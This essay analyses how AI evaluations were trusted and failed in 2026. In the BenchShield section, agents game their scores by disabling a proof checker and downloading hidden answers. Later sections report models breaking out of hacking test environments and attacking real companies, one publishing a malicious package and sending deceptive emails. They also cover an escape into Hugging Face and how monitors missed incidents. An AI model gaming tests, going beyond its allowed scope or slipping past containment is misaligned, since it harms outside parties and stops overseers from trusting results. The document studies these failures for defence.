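According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring its internal AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, measured on the company's own version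 of an Epoch index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because this estimate is so close to the twofold threshold, the choice of benchmarks and graders could determine whether Anthropic is found to have crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

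Asking people instead of models does not solve the problem. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In informal polls for METR's own autumn investigation, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

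Recent evidence on how well models judge is scattered and mostly unfavorable. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agent-based review found 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and the two reviews agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that were too lax, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. A grader with this bias will tend to miss the tests that inflate models' scores.

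METR's November update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. There is a stronger case for using models to help people find errors, as in Epoch's review of FrontierMath, where people checked what the models had flagged.

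### BenchShield and the infrastructure of a test

Audits look for faults in tasks and graders, while *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, September 2026) addresses agents under test that interfere with their own scores. It starts from two runs that both received full marks. One agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent submitted an invalid proof in a file that switched off Lean's check. The grader rebuilt the proof project from scratch in a separate environment, but the project included the agent's file, so the check was still off. The other agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customers. It found the benchmark's public source code, downloaded the hidden answers and put them into the required format.

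BenchShield divides a run into stages, from setup through the agent's work, the handover of its results and grading to the release of the score. It records events at each boundary and checks them against six rules. For example, the agent must not see protected answers or change anything that belongs to the grader, and a crash must not count as a pass. Language models review the evidence for a seventh item, whether the accepted result shows what the test was meant to show.

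Few tests have a stated trusted computing base (TCB), but Zheng and colleagues give one for BenchShield. It contains the computer that runs the evaluation, the operating system and container software, and BenchShield's checking and recording programs. The agent, its workspace and most of the code that comes with a task are untrusted. The grader is trusted only within its own boundary.

Researchers selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones and had people label them, which identified cheating in 314, or 69%. The proportion among all the public runs could be very different, because the researchers did not choose the 456 at random. The first attempt to cheat typically came 60% of the way through a run, after legitimate work, so inspecting only the start or the end would miss it.

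They then tested whether BenchShield can tell a cheating run from an honest one on a task where cheating is possible. They planned 180 runs but could carry out only 144.

| Kind of run | Runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no loophole | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with a loophole present | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 144 | 121 | 5 | 18 |

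Zheng and colleagues report that BenchShield was 96% accurate, but this counts only the 126 runs that got a verdict, of which it judged 121 correctly. Counting the 18 undecided runs, it was right about 84% of the time. It never certified a cheating run as clean, though with only 60 runs to test this, the true error rate could still be about 5%. The cheating runs were also replays of earlier ones, so none of the agents was trying to get around BenchShield. A model that saw only the transcript of each run was right 36% of the time. Approval from a monitor that reads only transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a score was earned without cheating.

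Putting the grader in a separate environment prevented most of the cheating that involved seeing answers, tampering with the grader or passing it extra files. No form of isolation helped when the grader treated crashes as passes or the task accepted answers obtained the wrong way.

BenchShield leaves the reviewing models out of its trusted computing base because their labels cannot change the recorded events. But the labels contribute to the final verdict. In the telecom case, the agent's file had the right format and arrived by the permitted route, and only a judgement about what the agent had downloaded exposed the cheating. If the reviewing model had taken the download for ordinary research, the run would presumably have passed, so the reviewer is trusted for this kind of cheating. The six reviewers in the experiments do not see each other's conclusions, but all run on Claude Opus 5, so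 a blind spot in that model could make them all fail together.

The rest of the TCB also has gaps. The researchers used a software tool to check their abstract model of the stages, but not the code that applies it, much as an A1 rating under the Orange Book covered only the design. BenchShield adds 34,000 lines of Python to the testing software, and although not all of that is trusted, the verified part of seL4 has only 7,500 lines. BenchShield also assumes that the operating system enforces the limits it reports. It does not guarantee that the grader captures what people wanted, so a SWE-bench task that rejects every correct repair could pass all six rules.

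### Corrections as evidence

OpenAI published an audit that reversed advice it had given five months earlier. Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath available and stated how many problems it had changed in the new one. METR published three incompatible figures for Sol, though it could have published only the one from its standard method. Defenders of the field can argue that this is how a test becomes trustworthy, since nobody could have found these errors in advance and each correction gives outsiders something to check. The website seals and card terminals had no such public record, and their buyers learned about the faults from researchers outside the schemes. OpenAI also says that better models make flaws easier to find.

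This is a good argument for the corrected tests, but it does little to support decisions people made earlier. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before the audit, and FrontierMath's errors were found only after developers had quoted its scores. Because SWE-bench's tasks are public, anyone can inspect them, but models had also learned some of the answers. FrontierMath keeps all but twelve of its problems private, which protects them from leaking into training data but leaves outsiders dependent on Epoch to find the mistakes.

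Much of the evidence behind safety decisions is never made public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main findings on risk, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence for errors like those in FrontierMath.

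Correcting the answers also doesn't show whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanically scored tests favour tidy tasks and so overstate what models can do in practice, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He credits METR with working on the gap. If he is right, even a perfectly graded benchmark could give scores that are too high, whereas the flawed answer keys made scores too low. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody can count on that when a model is close to a threshold.

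Epoch has recomputed some earlier models' scores on the corrected FrontierMath, so a developer that used the old scores in a safety decision can check whether the new ones would have changed that decision.

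## April–September 2026: One evaluator's test environments and four AI developers

Epoch could repair FrontierMath afterwards because a faulty mathematics problem does no harm while a model works on it, but a test of hacking ability can do damage as it runs. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google ran some of these tests in environments built by Irregular, an Israeli company with about 50 employees. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) called Irregular "a startup trusted by top AI labs". The phrase refers to Irregular's reputation, but the developers also trusted the company in the security sense, because a mistake in its network could let their models attack real companies.

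The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated network to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Developers switch off the filters that would block hacking in a released model to learn what the model can do without them. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." With the filters off, the policy that the model may attack only simulated machines depended mostly on the containment of the test environment.

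### Six runs out of 141,006

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its tests for similar incidents. It found signs that Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Among 141,006 runs it identified three incidents, involving six runs in Irregular's environments. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

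In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. It had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. At some point in each run the model recognised that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, also reports that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

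In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry while maintaining that the registry was simulated. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and got into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

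The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but the September post added one from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked another outside party. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally disabled its own practice target and tried eight times to leave the exercise, but had no way to do so. It then gained administrator access to the outside party's machine and saw one person's personal information. Anthropic missed this run in July and found it in August while collecting records to show METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incident as serious as the four.

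### The other three developers

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that a model had broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data. Meta confirmed its case on August 5. According to *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, in the engineer's newsletter Tech Trenches, a Meta spokesman told Reuters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access.

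Google confirmed on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May. Heather Adkins of Google said the model had stopped all three times. Google had notified the companies and the US authorities but had published nothing, and said one reason was that the model had stopped.

| Developer and model | Disclosed | What the model reached | Did it stop? |
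|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | September 9 | An outside party's machine and one person's data | No, after eight failed attempts to leave the exercise |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | July 30 | One company's credentials and customer database | No, in any of four runs |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | July 30 | 15 systems, and further infrastructure at a security company | No |
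| Anthropic, research model | July 30 | One company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the company was real |
| OpenAI, unnamed model | August 4 | One website and its data | OpenAI did not say |
| Meta, unnamed model | August 5 | One company | Unclear |
| Google, Gemini | September 18 | Three companies | Yes, each time, according to Google |

The table adds up to nine victims, the number in the newsletter's headline, but some may have been counted more than once. Irregular said in its August blog post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that models from several of its customers had attacked the same real domain.

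Every model that stopped had already got into a real system. Stopping may also have been partly luck. When Anthropic replayed its research model's run from various points, the model continued the attack in most replays. The three stops out of three at Google are also weak evidence, because a model that stops only 37% of the time would stop in all three runs about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

### What nobody had checked

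Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the configuration was wrong. They would have found out if a short program had tried to open an outside web page before each run.

OpenAI and Meta call the error a misconfiguration. Anthropic does too, but it also refers to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction to the same effect. A misconfiguration departs from a setting that both sides had agreed on, whereas a misunderstanding suggests that they never agreed on one. Irregular sometimes gives models internet access deliberately, because real attackers have it, and the first lesson in its post is to document each test's setup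 and assumptions with the customer. A written sentence about internet access that both companies had read would have been a security policy that somebody could check the network against.

Anthropic's prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. When the model met real systems, this false statement gave it a reason to treat them as part of the test, since test environments often contain realistic details. The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. The mistaken belief that the network was closed meant that the connection stayed open and that the model, whose judgement was the only protection left, was misled. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody has left the connection open.

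A truthful prompt might not have been enough to stop Mythos 5 from attacking. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew this claim, saying the models' own statements were not strong enough evidence for it. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the copy really was a simulation.

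Irregular checks its fictional company names against existing companies and websites, but it missed a little-known domain. The check can also go out of date, because somebody can register the name the next day. Irregular now plans to repeat it before each run. Internet standards reserve some endings, such as .example and .test, so that nobody can register names under them, but a model would easily recognise a target with such an address as fictional.

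The exercises did not always work. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it could not reach its intended target or had broken it. Anthropic now wants evaluators to confirm that each exercise can be solved before running it.

The last safeguard was log review, which in principle could have caught whatever the other safeguards missed. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, and that the incidents usually came after hundreds of steps. Both points are fair, but the error went unnoticed from January to July.

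Anthropic later checked whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real. Anthropic reports that the new monitors that block actions during a run catch this behaviour reliably.

### One scenario or three

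In its post, Irregular traces the incidents to a single evaluation scenario and says that the later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" from Anthropic's first one. It mainly discusses the case in which the target shared its name with a real company. Anthropic describes three different fictional scenarios in its July post, and only one of them involved a shared name.

Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, told The Record that the two accounts cannot both be true, and that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". His distinction resolves most of the conflict, because one wrong network setting could have affected several scenarios. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described this in an interview for Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, saying that a single operating environment ran "across multiple settings"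 and contained a single configuration error. So Irregular is right that there was one cause, but its post is misleading about the number of scenarios. Readers of the post alone would think that a better name check could have prevented everything, but that would not have stopped the malicious package.

Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, which fits, though Anthropic's total may include tests by other evaluators. But the rate only measures how often a model used the open connection. The connection itself was open in every run with the wrong setting, including all those in which the model stayed inside. The rate isn't very low for this kind of work either. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, and at 1 in 10,000 the chance of at least one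 incident in 5,000 runs is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.39, or 39%.

Outsiders cannot check the rate because Irregular did not publish the number of simulations or incidents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined on August 7 to say whether other customers had been affected. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) dates Irregular's post to August 14 and relays the criticism that it was "marketing spin". Irregular wrote that it timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment until five weeks later, so Irregular either did not yet know about Google's three cases or left them out.

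The accounts also differ on responsibility. Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, told Globes that the malicious package resulted partly from instructions that Anthropic gave the model and that Irregular could not see. He is right that the prompt contributed, and Anthropic concedes that it set no limits on where to look for the flag. But if Irregular could not see the prompts, nobody there could have noticed that they described a sealed network. Anthropic knew what was in its prompt but did not check the network.

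Irregular does not think the incident shows anything notable about any particular model. That is reasonable for the matching name, because the real site had weak security and most advanced models could have broken into it. But Anthropic's tests found large differences between models in how readily they went out of bounds, which is a separate matter from skill.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The incident that led Anthropic to search its records had a different cause. OpenAI was running the test itself, also with its filters off, in an environment with almost no connection to the outside. According to OpenAI, the models could only install software packages, through a proxy inside its network that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this proxy and used it, along with other weaknesses, to get out of the environment and into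 Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained solutions to the test.

The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* puts the intrusion at roughly 17,600 recorded actions and says that the campaign touched four accounts on four outside services. Axios reports that an agent entered one third-party system because that system held information related to CyberGym, the project behind the benchmark. As in Irregular's exercises, a model pursued its assigned task on the wrong systems.

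The proxy served as a reference monitor for OpenAI's environment, so containment depended on it, but it was third-party software with an undiscovered vulnerability. A general-purpose package proxy has to handle files from many sources, so it is unlikely to be as easy to analyse as James Anderson's panel required a reference monitor to be.

A quick test for internet access would have exposed Irregular's error, but OpenAI's environment would have passed that test. Somebody would have had to attack the proxy to find its flaw beforehand. Anthropic now asks evaluators to let the model being tested try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This could catch both kinds of fault, though a failed escape is weak evidence that a stronger model would also fail.

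OpenAI's case also weakens the argument that developers should bring such tests in-house. OpenAI controlled the environment, the prompt and the monitoring, and its models still got out. Martin calls this a genuine sandbox escape, unlike the incidents at Irregular, where the models used a connection that was already open.

### A shared vendor as a common cause

In Rausand's terms, the root cause was the wrong network setting, and the coupling factor was that four developers used the same vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes the affair as a problem in the evaluation supply chain.

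Some arithmetic shows what sharing does to the risk. Suppose any test environment has a 5% chance per year of an unnoticed opening to the internet. If four developers each build their own, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are exposed in the same year is

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625,

or about six in a million. With one shared environment it is 5%. But the chance that at least one developer is exposed is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, with separate environments, and still only 5% with the shared one. The average number of exposed developers is 0.2 per year either way. Sharing makes exposure rarer, but when it happens it affects everyone.

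The four developers' results are less useful for checking one another if all the tests ran on one vendor's machines, because a fault there can distort every result in the same direction and leave no unaffected company for comparison. A government official who reads that four companies' models passed a hacking test could then mistake the results for four independent pieces of evidence. Open internet access could raise a model's score by letting it look things up, or lower it by drawing the model away from the flag. The SC Media commentary therefore argues that contracts should let customers find out later which of their runs used a faulty configuration. To make that possible, the evaluator would have to record the version and settings behind every run.

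Sharing a vendor also sped up the repair. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, and two days later Irregular warned OpenAI. If the four developers had used separate vendors with separate faults, each vendor would have had to discover its own. But Irregular could pass on the warning only after a customer had found the error, and all four customers had run tests without noticing it. Anthropic found it because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look.

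The model itself is another coupling factor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and in an evaluation that began on July 25 it deliberately gave models internet access. AISI told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. It found 19 events in which models went out of bounds. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's model. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent deceptive emails to real software developers during this evaluation. Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in two organisations' environments, one open to the internet by mistake and the other by choice, so a developer would not solve this problem by changing vendors. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour, whereas the error at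 Irregular lasted for months.

### The case for shared evaluators

Developers have good reasons to use outside evaluators. Anthropic writes that its partners offer an independent assessment and a wider range of scenarios than it could build alone. OpenAI writes of its external testing that it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results because repeating such expensive work would have wasted effort. Specialists may also build more secure environments. If a specialist's environment had a 2% chance of an unnoticed opening, instead of 5% for each developer's own, the average number of exposed developers would fall from 0.2 to 0.08 per year.

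The strongest reason for outside evaluation is that without it the public has only the developer's word. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how AISI got around that model's safeguards but could not properly test OpenAI's final version, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the problem. The article also calls AISI "a trusted third-party evaluator". AISI deserves some of that confidence, but it disclosed its own incident in August, and skill at attacking models is not evidence that an evaluator's test environments are sealed.

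Working conditions also affect whether a specialist does better than its customers. Irregular says that it usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, which leaves little time to check the network, the prompt and the logs. Its customers presumably set that schedule. They also pay the evaluator, as vendors paid the laboratories that certified card terminals, though here the developers suffer too if a test goes wrong. Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no customers over the incidents and that its relations with them had strengthened. The customers may be satisfied with the repairs, or they may have few alternatives.

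Developers can share an evaluator without depending on it alone. The evaluator controls the network, while the developer runs the model and sees every action it proposes. The developer can therefore use a monitor that ends a run when the model tries to leave the test environment, even if the evaluator's network is open. If such a monitor missed one attempt in ten, independently of the network error, it would have prevented nine in ten of the incidents at Irregular. To stay independent, the monitor has to judge the model's actions without relying on the model's explanation of them.

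### Since September

Anthropic had resumed external cybersecurity evaluations by August 31, after asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its new practices. On October 1, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was resuming most of its tests, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

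In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It recommends stating the scope of each task, restricting network access to an approved list where possible, and expecting that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not lead to one. By that definition, a run with an open connection that the model never used would probably count, so Irregular would have many more events to report than its rate suggests. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

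METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its own paid model access in March and later tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. An initial scan found no evidence that models had attacked outsiders during METR's own evaluations.

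The eight weeks would have ended in early November. METR published its report on Anthropic's research at about that time, but The Indian Express notes that this was a separate project. By mid-November, neither METR's findings on the incidents nor the white paper on safe testing that Irregular promised in August appeared to have been published. Public accounts of what happened in Irregular's environments still came mainly from Irregular and its customers.

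## 2026: AI developers, auditors and customers described as "trusted"

Four developers trusted Irregular in both the everyday sense and the security sense. During 2026, AI companies also called themselves, some of their customers and the outsiders who inspect them "trusted". The payroll company needed to know who trusts its rented server, to do what, against which failures, and on what evidence. The answers to those questions are very different for suppliers, customers and auditors, even though all three are called "trusted".

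### The Trusted Tech Alliance

A group of technology companies launched the Trusted Tech Alliance at the Munich Security Conference on February 13, 2026. The launch statement from the Trusted Tech Alliance (2026) names 15 signatories, including Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Ericsson. Three days later, Microsoft (2026) counted 16. The extra company is ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. ASML probably signed just after the first version of the statement went out, since it appears in another version that a news site ran as *Global Tech Giants Unite in Munich to Launch Trusted Tech Alliance*.

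The alliance wants governments and businesses to trust foreign suppliers at a time of trade disputes. Its members promise to follow five principles whatever country they come from. The last column of the table suggests evidence a buyer could ask for.

| Principle | What members commit to | What a buyer could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent governance and ethical conduct | Strong corporate governance | Hard to say, since few companies would admit to breaking it |
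| Operational transparency, secure development, independent assessment | Building technology securely and managing it throughout its life | An outside reviewer's report on the product |
| Oversight of the supply chain and security | Binding security and quality terms with suppliers | The clauses in those contracts |
| An open, cooperative and resilient digital ecosystem | Support for cooperation and innovation | Hard to say |
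| Respect for the rule of law and data protection | Protecting customers' data | A record of government demands for data |

The launch statement describes the practices as "clear, verifiable", and Business Standard (2026) quotes Ericsson's chief executive on "verifiable trust practices". "Verifiable" means that somebody could check the practices, but the statement doesn't name anybody who will. Valasys Media, relaying a Reuters report, writes that the alliance expects members to verify themselves and that independent assessment is possible. TeckNexus' *Trusted Tech Alliance Launches Global Trust Framework* describes a public scheme with evidence requirements and independent verification as still to come. At its launch, the alliance relied on self-reporting, as TRUSTe had. A large buyer of cloud services is better placed than a website visitor, though, because it can demand the documents before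 signing a contract.

The fifth principle also leaves out the failure that many foreign buyers worry about most. A cloud company that respects the rule of law will obey a lawful order from its own government to hand over a customer's data. A promise of good conduct doesn't protect the data from such an order, but encryption does if the customer holds the key, as with the payroll company's backups.

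### Promises that a company can change

The principles concern how members will behave in future, and a company can change its plans. A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable, took effect on February 24, eleven days after the launch. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

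Anthropic made the change openly, and there is no sign that it broke the alliance's principles. But anyone who had counted on the pledge was depending on a text that the company could rewrite on its own. Anthropic may still pause work without the pledge, as it did when it halted cybersecurity evaluations in July, but outsiders now have less reason to expect it to.

A buyer also depends on a supplier to report its own failures. OpenAI, which was not among the alliance's founders, apologised to Australia in late September. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the access took place in June and that the company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. The public learned the agencies' names about three months after the event. If OpenAI needed most of that time to notice the access, its monitoring was weak, and if it knew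 early, the people who use those agencies were depending on its willingness to tell them. Testing the model would not reveal weak monitoring or late disclosure.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

When customers are described as "trusted", the AI company is the one trusting them. OpenAI's models refuse many requests about hacking to avoid helping criminals break into computers. These refusals also hinder defenders, who have to find the same weaknesses to repair them. In February 2026 OpenAI started a pilot that relaxed the refusals for approved users, and its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* called the pilot an "identity and trust-based framework". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

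OpenAI later renamed the programme Daybreak. Its tiers at the end of November 2026 were as follows, according to OpenAI.

| Tier | Who can get it | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Normal refusals and no access to the special cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but usually not on GPT-6 Astra or newer models |
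| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra and newer models too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Some Red organisations | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

Before OpenAI approves a customer, its policy depends on the model's refusals, which a dishonest customer has to get around. After approval, the policy depends much more on the customer. Approval therefore makes the customer trusted in the security sense, and the checks beforehand are supposed to show that the customer is also trustworthy. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI writes that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." "Trust" here must mean something like confidence, because dependence on the customer increases automatically with access.

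### What an identity check can show

An individual applicant must pass a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" check that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These checks give good evidence that the applicant is a real adult with a particular name. They discourage people who need to stay anonymous, and they give OpenAI someone to pursue if something goes wrong. But they give little evidence of the applicant's intentions, and they can't show whether the applicant owns the computers to be tested. A request to find weaknesses in a web server looks the same whether it comes from the server's administrator or from an attacker.

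Individuals must also log in with a physical security key. When a user registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information from it that identifies the key's model, much as a bank could check a TPM's signed report. The key protects the account from someone who has stolen only the password, but it offers no protection if the owner lends it to a friend.

For organisations, much of the evidence comes from the customer. OpenAI's published contract terms require the customer to guarantee that its answers on the application form are true, not to share its login credentials, and to report suspected misuse. The customer must also cover certain losses if somebody uses those credentials in breach of the terms, and OpenAI can cut off its access at any time. This is stronger than a TRUSTe seal, because a company that lies on the form risks paying for the damage. But a thief who set up a company to get access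 may not care about that risk, and an honest employer may not know how one of its engineers uses the access.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says frankly that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Some arithmetic shows why they couldn't. Suppose 5,000 people have access, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing it or letting somebody else do so. The chance of at least one such case in a year is

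1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.993, or 99.3%.

The controls that apply after approval therefore matter at least as much as the vetting. Approved users can still get refusals, and OpenAI's systems may block or slow a risky request or send it to another model. Reduced refusals stay off until an administrator or user turns them on. Approval also doesn't entitle customers to the option of having OpenAI keep none of their data, so records should usually remain for a later investigation.

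The vetting process has also failed. On August 19, users in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* reported losing their access. OpenAI staff blamed a technical issue and asked them to verify again, and several were then rejected. OpenAI later wrote that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. Removing access and verifying users again would make sense in that case, but also if OpenAI had only lost track of who had passed.

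By the end of November there appeared to be no confirmed public case of OpenAI's programme reaching people it had not vetted. The closest known case concerns Anthropic, which restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners in April. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, describes a private Discord group that got in on the day of the announcement. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information from a data leak at another company. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) adds that the group did not use the model for hacking, to avoid detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment.

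By this account, the contractor had legitimate access and the others did not, so another identity check at the start would have made no difference. A monitor that detects only attacks would also have missed the group, which was building simple websites. Restricting access to known devices or network addresses might have stopped them, and OpenAI requires approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

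Outside evaluators used to test models mainly just before release, though OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) show that assessors of its o3 model, including METR and Apollo Research, also received early versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is not enough. A developer may use a model internally for months before release, and a dangerous model could do harm during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot see by questioning the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo cites the attack on Hugging Face as an incident that no test of the final version could have caught.

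In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge. On September 29 they and other technology leaders signed a voluntary White House accord. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

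Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Terms that affect its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
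| METR | Anthropic | The risks of the company's models | METR publishes its own results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How the company builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays it, and the two run a joint business group |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities, within agreed limits on access |
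| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In all five cases the developer chose the evaluator, but payment varies. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well meet this standard. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, and the joint business group conflicts with that. A bad report from Accenture could upset a commercial partner as well as a client. The laboratories that certified card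 terminals faced a milder form of this problem, since vendors paid them only for the tests.

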